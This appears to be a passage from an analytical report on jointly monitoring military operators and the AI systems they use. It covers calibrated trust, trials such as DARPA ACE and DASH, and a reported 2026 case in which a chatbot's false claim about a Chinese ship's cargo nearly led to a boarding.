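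### Data in enemy hands

Records of when operators tire and which errors they miss would help an enemy plan an attack. Suppose a night crew misses 10 per cent of the software's errors in the first half of its shift and 40 per cent in the second. If an enemy sends decoys at random times, the crew misses, on average, 25 per cent of those that fool the software. An enemy who has the crew's records can send the decoys only in the second half, when the crew misses 40 per cent.

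Removing names from monitoring data does not protect the unit, because an enemy can exploit its weaknesses without knowing who has them. Pooled results are the safest for individuals but may be the most valuable to an attacker. In 2018, observers noticed that a public map of anonymous exercise data from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases and the routes people ran around them.

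Even without the data, an enemy could guess that night crews tire, while a unit that keeps no records may never find out how badly its own crews perform. If the unit used the data to shorten its shifts and cut misses in the second half to 15 per cent, even an enemy with the full record would get fewer decoys through than an uninformed enemy did before. The security risk is acceptable only if the unit acts on what it learns, because collecting the data without changing the shifts would give the enemy an advantage without helping the crew.

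The U.S. Naval Institute article on autonomous wingmen lists network and data security among the things aviators must be able to trust. The simplest way to protect data about the operators is to collect less of it. A unit can also keep raw records on local equipment, delete them after review and treat the pooled results as secret.

### Conditions for acceptance

Being open about the monitoring has the best experimental and survey support. In the preprint by Ravid and colleagues, more transparent monitoring was associated with better attitudes to work (a correlation of 0.24 across 13 samples) and a stronger sense of the employer's support (0.37 across five). *The power of precision* (2024), which surveyed employees several times, found that monitoring by algorithm could make an organisation seem fairer, especially when the algorithm was transparent. In the preprint, giving workers some control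 over when or how they were monitored was also associated with a greater sense of fairness (0.26 across seven samples). Openness makes monitoring more acceptable, but it may not make people work any better. Only two of the preprint's samples tested its effect on how well people did their tasks, and only two tested its effect on stress, which was too few to analyse.

Researchers have also tested whether it helps to state the purpose of monitoring, with conflicting results. In the preprint, monitoring for safety or administration was associated with better task performance (0.20), monitoring to appraise staff with a smaller gain (0.08), and monitoring without an explanation with a slight loss (−0.05). The confidence intervals overlap, however, and Siegel and colleagues found no such pattern. Another reason to state the purpose is that people cannot object to a new use of the data if the unit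 never told them the original one.

Separating monitoring from punishment has only indirect experimental support. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre that analysed some of their calls, and to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to quit.

| Purpose of the analysis | By an algorithm | By a person |
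|---|---|---|
| To evaluate performance | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| To help the worker improve | 4.34 | 4.55 |

The purpose of the monitoring mattered more than who did it. But these people had no real job to quit, and being evaluated is not the same as being punished. The airline programmes are better evidence that monitoring can be kept separate from punishment, although no study has compared them with similar programmes that allowed punishment.

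Schlund and Zitek also tested whether it helps to have a person do the monitoring. Students thought up attractions for a theme park after either a research assistant or a supposed AI had told their group that it was producing too few ideas. Those monitored by the AI averaged 6.07 ideas, and those monitored by the assistant averaged 8.37. When the experiment was repeated with the criticism sent to both groups in the same written form, the averages were 6.18 and 7.74. Neither experiment had an unmonitored group, so they cannot show whether either kind of monitoring was better than none. They do suggest that a squadron should let an instructor discuss the record with operators before it relies on automatic criticism.

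Feedback to the operator is the hardest condition to judge. Siegel and colleagues found more stress when the monitoring system gave feedback (a correlation of 0.27 in four samples) than when it did not (−0.02 in 11), and lower job satisfaction as well. But all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with it came from real workplaces, where monitoring is more stressful anyway. The comparison cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of being in a real workplace.

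Older studies of performance are more favourable to monitoring. In a meta-analysis of monitoring used to give feedback, Carroll (2006) found that more monitoring was associated with better performance. *The Invisible Eye*, a pair of field studies that included call centres, linked more frequent assessment to better call quality. In joint monitoring, feedback is also meant to help operators correct their trust in the machine, a purpose it doesn't have in most offices. A unit should probably give operators feedback, but in a debriefing with the correct answers rather than as a running score.

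Limits on access to the record are a plausible safeguard, but they are untested. Pilots accepted flight data analysis with a gatekeeper, and many would probably have refused it otherwise, but nobody has run the same programme with and without one. Early deletion and a right for operators to see both halves of the record are also sensible precautions, but no direct evidence supports them. A military gatekeeper would need to be someone the crew trusts and whose promotion does not depend on the crew's commander.

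## Joint monitoring in military units

The published military examples of joint monitoring are trials and surveys, not routine practice in operational units. Most recorded far more about one side of the team than the other. The closest to a full joint record is a contractor's design for fighter pilots, which its developers had tested only in virtual reality.

### Pilots and dogfighting software

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop software that could fly a fighter in a dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the software first controlled a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, in December 2022. In a study of trust, Air Force test pilots also flew L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa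 while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a live-flight experiment in which nine pilots did a mission-management task while software flew their aircraft against an opponent. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the software, how much they looked over to check it, and how hard they were working. They compared these measures with the pilots' own trust ratings. They did not assess whether the pilots' trust was appropriate, too high or too low, leaving that question for later work.

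That question needs a record of the machine as well, because a count of disengagements mixes good judgement with under-trust.

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), from the contractor SoarTech, sets out a design for monitoring both a pilot and dogfighting software, based on Okamura and Yamada's conditions for over-trust and under-trust. The system would infer the pilot's trust from sensors, takeovers and attention to other tasks. A separate program would estimate the software's performance from its past results in similar situations, and the pilot's helmet display would show the estimate, for example as a 75 per cent chance of winning in the next 30 seconds.

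Pilots who tried a virtual-reality version liked a simpler indicator that showed the software's estimate of whether it was attacking, defending or neither. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and Taylor warned that it would be useless unless it was reliable. Checking its reliability would take many fights. If the display showed 75 per cent in 40 fights and the software won 30 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate would still run from 59 to 87 per cent. Simulators can supply more fights, but DARPA found some differences between simulated and live results.

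Even with a reliable figure, the pilot could not decide whether to take over without an estimate of their own chance of winning. Taylor also found that different companies' software did not produce equivalent data, and that the software revised its assessments several times a second, faster than a pilot could follow.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a later experiment from the same programme. It measured pilots' gaze, head position, workload and trust in live combat manoeuvres, with and without a system meant to help them divide their attention between the autonomous software and their other tasks. With the system, task performance and trust rose and workload fell. This result is useful for a busy cockpit, but the software only appeared to be flying the aircraft, so the experiment cannot establish whether the higher trust was deserved.

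There is little public evidence of the software's own skill. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that when officials described the X-62A's dogfights in April 2024, they called the results impressive but withheld the software's win/loss ratio for national security reasons. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, said that safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but even 20 dogfights without a disengagement, for example, would be compatible with needing one in every seven. Because the safety pilots were there to prevent accidents, the lack of disengagements also reveals little about whether the software fought well.

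### Trust in automatic collision avoidance

The Air Force has much longer experience with a simpler machine, an automatic ground collision avoidance system that takes control of a fighter and pulls up when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In *Trust Research in AFRL*, Lyons (2021) summarised an Air Force Research Laboratory study that followed F-16 pilots' trust in the system from 2015 to 2018.

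| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Pilots' trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | about 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | about 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | about 34% |

The activation rate seems to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over. In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors made them uncertain, and some units flew with it switched off. Trust then grew as more pilots experienced it and heard stories about aircraft it had saved. Lyons emphasises a video of a student it rescued. Pilots also found that chevrons on their display made its behaviour predictable, and in training they triggered a similar recovery themselves.

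This is the best military evidence that trust can improve without anyone monitoring individual pilots. The system is also easy to learn from, because a pilot usually knows at once whether the aircraft pulled up for a good reason. An analyst who accepts a false mark on drone footage gets no such immediate feedback.

However, the study does not show that the final level of trust was right. Rescue videos leave out pilots who died because the system failed to act. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half, so some doubters may have dropped out. A direct test for over-trust would compare how close to the ground pilots flew before and after they came to trust the system. If they flew lower because they expected a rescue, that would be behavioural adaptation.

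The laboratory combined the two kinds of evidence for the fleet as a whole, giving activation data to the people responsible for the system and using pilots' answers to help engineers improve it. By the third year, a fix was on its way for the needless activations that had worried pilots the year before, so the pilots' distrust had been useful evidence about the machine.

### Battle plans and triage

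In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of battle-management experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the third, seven development teams worked with American, British and Canadian operators on software that proposes courses of action, such as a route for a bomber and the aircraft to support it. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of those from the best system were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

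Those figures measure people and software on the same task, which is rare. If they hold for ordinary operators and ordinary use, trusting the software too little would be the more serious mistake here, because an operator who discards its plan and writes another lowers the chance of a valid plan from 97 to 48 per cent. But the comparison is between the best machine and typical people, and the simulation did not fully include weather. Human organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand instead.

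The published figures also don't show how well the operators and the system performed together. About three in every 100 plans from the best system would be bad, and a commander needs to know whether operators noticed them. The only evidence on trust is participants' comments. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this raised her trust. Her comment suggests that her trust was well calibrated, since she treated the plans as drafts, but it doesn't show how the other participants used them.

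The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tested a different basis for trust, shared priorities, in October 2025, using methods from DARPA's In the Moment programme. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes Dstl's trials in Colchester and at Brize Norton on triage decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to treat an injured attacker before a victim. Researchers recorded each participant's priorities in desktop and virtual-reality scenarios. They then showed the participant decisions from an AI that imitated a lead medic and asked whether the participant would delegate to that medic. The AI's priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

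Dstl had records of both the person and the machine, which it needed to tell whether their values matched. But a match in values does not measure trustworthiness in the sense of how often the machine is right. A medic might hand patients to an AI that shares his priorities but misjudges who is bleeding to death. Because the trial did not tell people they were dealing with an AI, it measured trust in a like-minded colleague, which may not carry over to a machine that people know is a machine. Dstl's account gives no results.

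| Work | Machine | Operator | Were the records combined? | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa dogfight flights | No skill score among the trust measures | Disengagements, checks, workload, trust ratings | No | Researchers who ran the flights |
| SoarTech display | Estimated chance of winning | Sensors, takeovers, attention | By design, in a prototype | The contractor |
| Collision avoidance | Activations and saves | Surveys and interviews | For the fleet, not for each pilot | The Air Force laboratory |
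| DASH 3 | Speed and validity of plans | Speed and validity of plans, comments on trust | Compared only | The US Air Force |
| Triage trials | Match with the participant's priorities | Priorities, willingness to delegate | Yes, without a measure of accuracy | Dstl |

Everyone listed in the last column ran, funded or sold the work. That is normal for military research, but an independent evaluation would be more useful than another trial of the same kind.

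### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led to an armed boarding. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) relied on unnamed sources, four of them according to The Indian Express. The Pentagon and the command involved did not respond to requests for comment, so no official account confirms or corrects the story.

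In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the US military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely and found the mistake.

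Retellings of CNN's story differ on whether the analyst or the chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public information, which matters for monitoring. According to The Indian Express, the analyst gave the chatbot a mix of both. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describe the chatbot as combining them. If the chatbot found some of the material itself, the analyst may never have seen it. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, as The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

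The table shows which records could have raised a flag at each step. Nobody has said publicly which of them existed.

| Step | Machine record | Operator record |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst asks about the manifest | The chatbot's error rate on test manifests | Whether the analyst had used it for this kind of question before |
| Chatbot names nuclear components | Whether the claim links to a line in the manifest, and whether the chatbot repeats it when asked again | Whether the analyst opened that line after seeing the answer |
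| AI writes the report | A label on the passages that AI produced | How long the analyst spent on the draft and what changed |
| Report circulates and forces prepare | The same label, still attached | Whether anyone who gave orders had opened the underlying intelligence |

The most useful flag would probably have come at the second step, when the chatbot made a claim about nuclear components that matched no line in the manifest and the analyst accepted it without going back to check. Together, these are a strong reason to stop. Either one alone would be a weaker reason, because chatbots often paraphrase correctly without linking to a source and analysts often skip checks that would have found nothing.

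The people in the last step never used the chatbot. They relied on a report in a familiar format and may not have known that AI had produced it. A monitor that covered only the analyst would have missed them, although they were the ones preparing to act. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Daniel Suitor of the AI vendor Legion Intelligence proposes that each intelligence product carry a record of what AI suggested and what the analyst accepted or rejected. Suitor has a commercial interest in AI software, but his proposal fits this case well.

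Neither record would have caught every version of the error. If the manifest listed a pump with both civilian and nuclear uses, the chatbot could have linked its claim to the right line and repeated it consistently, and the analyst could have read that line without knowing enough about pumps to object. Both records would have looked sound, as they would if the original intelligence was false. In either case, only someone with other knowledge or another source could have stopped the report, and The Indian Express credits experienced analysts with eventually doing so.

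Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts trusted AI too readily. That may be true, but testing each analyst with planted errors would be fairer than judging them by age.

Examining every exchange this closely would be impractical. More than 1.3 million US defence personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in its first five months and wrote tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. If the total was 30 million, they wrote about 200,000 a day, and a monitor that flagged 1 per cent would raise 2,000 flags daily. Reports that could send armed people onto a foreign ship are far rarer. Requiring a second analyst to open the sources of every such report would have added little work and might have stopped this one early, without anyone having to judge the first analyst's trust. A joint record would still show whether people followed the rule.

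### Tempo, feedback and the number of decisions

How a unit can use joint monitoring depends on how fast its members make decisions and how soon they learn whether those decisions were right. The entries below are rough, since each setting includes easier and harder tasks.

| Setting | Time to decide | When the true answer arrives | Cases to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | Seconds | Often at once | Many, in training and simulators |
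| Air defence | Seconds to minutes | Soon after firing, less often after holding fire | Few real engagements |
| Targeting | Minutes to days | After a strike, mainly for what was hit | Up to thousands in a campaign |
| Intelligence analysis | Hours to days | Weeks later or never | Many reports, few confirmed |

Flying is the best place to build the records because pilots train often, instructors know what happened, and results come quickly. However, supervisors are poorly placed to intervene, since the fight may be over before anyone has read the data.

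In air defence, the most useful comparison may be between what the equipment is doing and what the crew believes it is doing. In December 2024, during US operations against the Houthis, the cruiser *Gettysburg* targeted two US Navy fighters returning from a mission and shot one down. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Link 16, a data link that shares the positions of friendly forces, had failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Investigators cited "expectation and false belief" that the link and the electronic identification system were working properly. This was not an AI failure, but a simple alarm could have compared the state of the link with the crew's decisions and warned them before they fired on an aircraft marked "unknown", without measuring their heart rates or gaze. Unlike the mistake of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, this crew's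 mistake concerned something the equipment could have measured.

Targeting involves many more decisions, but the knowledge needed to make them can sit in a system that nobody consults. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report on a US strike in February 2026 that hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that an intelligence analyst's note had gone unread and that the relevant systems did not exchange data. If the note never reached the reviewer's screen, a log of the reviewer's clicks could have shown no mistake, so connecting the systems should come before monitoring the people who use them.

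Intelligence analysts usually have time to check the machine's output properly. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* notes that a machine may find a connection in seconds while analysts wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, validate sources and approve the product. Feedback is harder to get, though planted errors can provide some.

Monitoring a report's author will become less useful as AI writes more reports. In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had used AI to create its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Such a report has no analyst whose checks a unit could record, so the operator to monitor is the person who reads it.

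### What the rules ask for

US policy in 2026 has focused on spreading AI quickly. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI Acceleration Strategy that aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels", according to a memo quoted by Hindustan Times. ExecutiveBiz reports that a White House memorandum in June directed military and intelligence organisations to adopt advanced AI.

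CNN's sources described much less agreement on how to check the results. Different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and no single standard governs how analysts verify the tools' output. One source said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. The sources are unnamed officials, and particular units may have strict rules of their own.

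Weapons have had firmer rules than chatbots. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, called for controls that trained operators could readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and training on the system's capabilities and limits. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI called for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves. A unit could meet these requirements without ever recording whether its operators rely on the system at the right times. A directive on weapons would also probably not cover a chatbot that drafts an intelligence report, even if a commander sends an armed party to board a ship because of that report.

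In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues write in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that an Army laboratory was then assigned to develop standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons. Common standards would help with SoarTech's problem of each supplier's software producing different data. However, a test standard does not require a unit to keep measuring trust once it has the weapon.

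### Rivalry and machine speed

Some officials argue that armed forces and intelligence agencies can't be this careful. CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Ellis has called AI vital to keeping an intelligence lead over China.

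An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief gives the most detailed case, and begins with cyber defence. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. A defender who must wait for a person to approve a repair may lose to an attacker whose software acts without human approval. The piece argues that human review can be both a safeguard and a disadvantage if a rival lets machines decide.

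This is right for some decisions, since a crew has no time to deliberate about a missile that will arrive in 40 seconds. But the argument in the opinion piece covers only a particular class of decisions, and according to the piece, people add real value in planning and intelligence analysis. The Chinese ship belongs with those slower cases. A cargo ship moving at 15 knots covers 15 nautical miles in an hour, so spending an hour reading the manifest is unlikely to have let it escape.

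Much of joint monitoring also takes place before or after a crew decides whether to fire. A unit can measure its crews in exercises, review their logs afterwards and decide in advance which tasks to automate, none of which delays a shot. Units depend more on what they learned beforehand when their crews will have less time in combat.

The Cipher Brief piece also poses a dilemma about the human reviewer. The AI saves little time if the reviewer repeats all of its work, but the review achieves little if the reviewer repeats none of it. Checking an answer is often much quicker than producing it, so a reviewer can check the AI's work without redoing it all. For example, finding one line in a manifest takes less time than analysing the whole shipment. Instructors can measure how well reviewers do this, which should matter both to people who want faster decisions and to people who want safer ones.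 If an instructor plants 20 false targets in a list and the reviewer passes 18 of them, the review is mostly a formality, and the commander should improve it or stop relying on it.

Automatic adjustment might keep up with the fight where human supervisors could not. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled a team planning a strike on an air defence network in a coastal city. In their equations, the AI gains authority as the operator's trust and the team's shared understanding rise, and loses it as uncertainty grows:

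rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the last two terms cancel and the AI's authority rises at a rate of 0.18. After about 30 simulated minutes, however, trust collapsed too fast for the controls to reduce that authority smoothly. The AI lost its authority abruptly, and the estimated military advantage turned negative.

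No people took part in the simulation, so it shows what the equations imply, not how a crew would behave. It does point to a danger in the design. Maathuis and Cools intend the trust term to be calibrated, but an operator who trusts the AI too much would raise it and so give the AI more authority at the worst time. A safer rule would base authority on measurements of the machine's results and of how often the operator catches its errors.

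Haste is risky in a rivalry too. Some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. If that pressure contributed to the false report, it helped bring the United States close to a confrontation with the rival it was trying to outpace. Slow decisions can also be fatal, so the choice between speed and caution should depend on the task and its measured error rates.

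### A commander's trust in a particular crew and system

A joint record can show a commander how many of the software's errors a crew catches and how many of its correct answers the crew rejects, which separate test scores and qualifications cannot show.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers in an exercise and gets 950 right. Crew A catches 80 per cent of the system's errors but also rejects 2 per cent of its correct answers. Crew B catches 40 per cent of the errors and rejects no correct answers.

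| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 19 | 0 |
| Total mistakes | 29 | 30 |

The totals are almost equal, but the crews suit different work. The commander should prefer Crew A when accepting a wrong answer could mean striking a school, while Crew B may be the better choice when rejecting a right answer could mean letting a missile through.

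Now suppose an update makes the software right 990 times in 1,000, and both crews check its answers as they did before. Crew A accepts 2 wrong answers and rejects about 20 right ones, for 22 mistakes in all. Crew B accepts 6 wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, so it now makes far fewer mistakes overall. The commander therefore has to base trust on how a crew performs with a particular version of the software, and test the two together again after an update. The update may also change how the crews work, since people tend to catch a smaller share of a machine's errors when it makes fewer of them.

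The record also needs enough cases. If Crew A caught 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its catch rate would still run from 71 to 87 per cent. A squadron could collect 100 cases over several exercises if the crew and the software stayed the same for that long. If either changed, the commander could combine results from similar crews, but would then know less about Crew A in particular.

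Such a record can justify trust only for conditions like those in the exercise. A crew that catches decoys in the desert by day has not shown that it can do so in a forest at night, and instructors can plant only the faults they have thought of. The commander could limit the crew's authority to match, for instance by letting it act on the software's answers in clear weather but requiring a second source in haze. Aviation already clears people and aircraft for some missions and not others, and the *Proceedings* article proposed the same for an autonomous wingman. With a joint record, a commander could clear a crew and its software together.

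Records of the machine may be harder to get than records of its operators, since Taylor reported a heavy dependence on software suppliers for useful and reliable data. An armed force could reduce that dependence by requiring access to the data in its contracts and having its own testers choose the planted errors.
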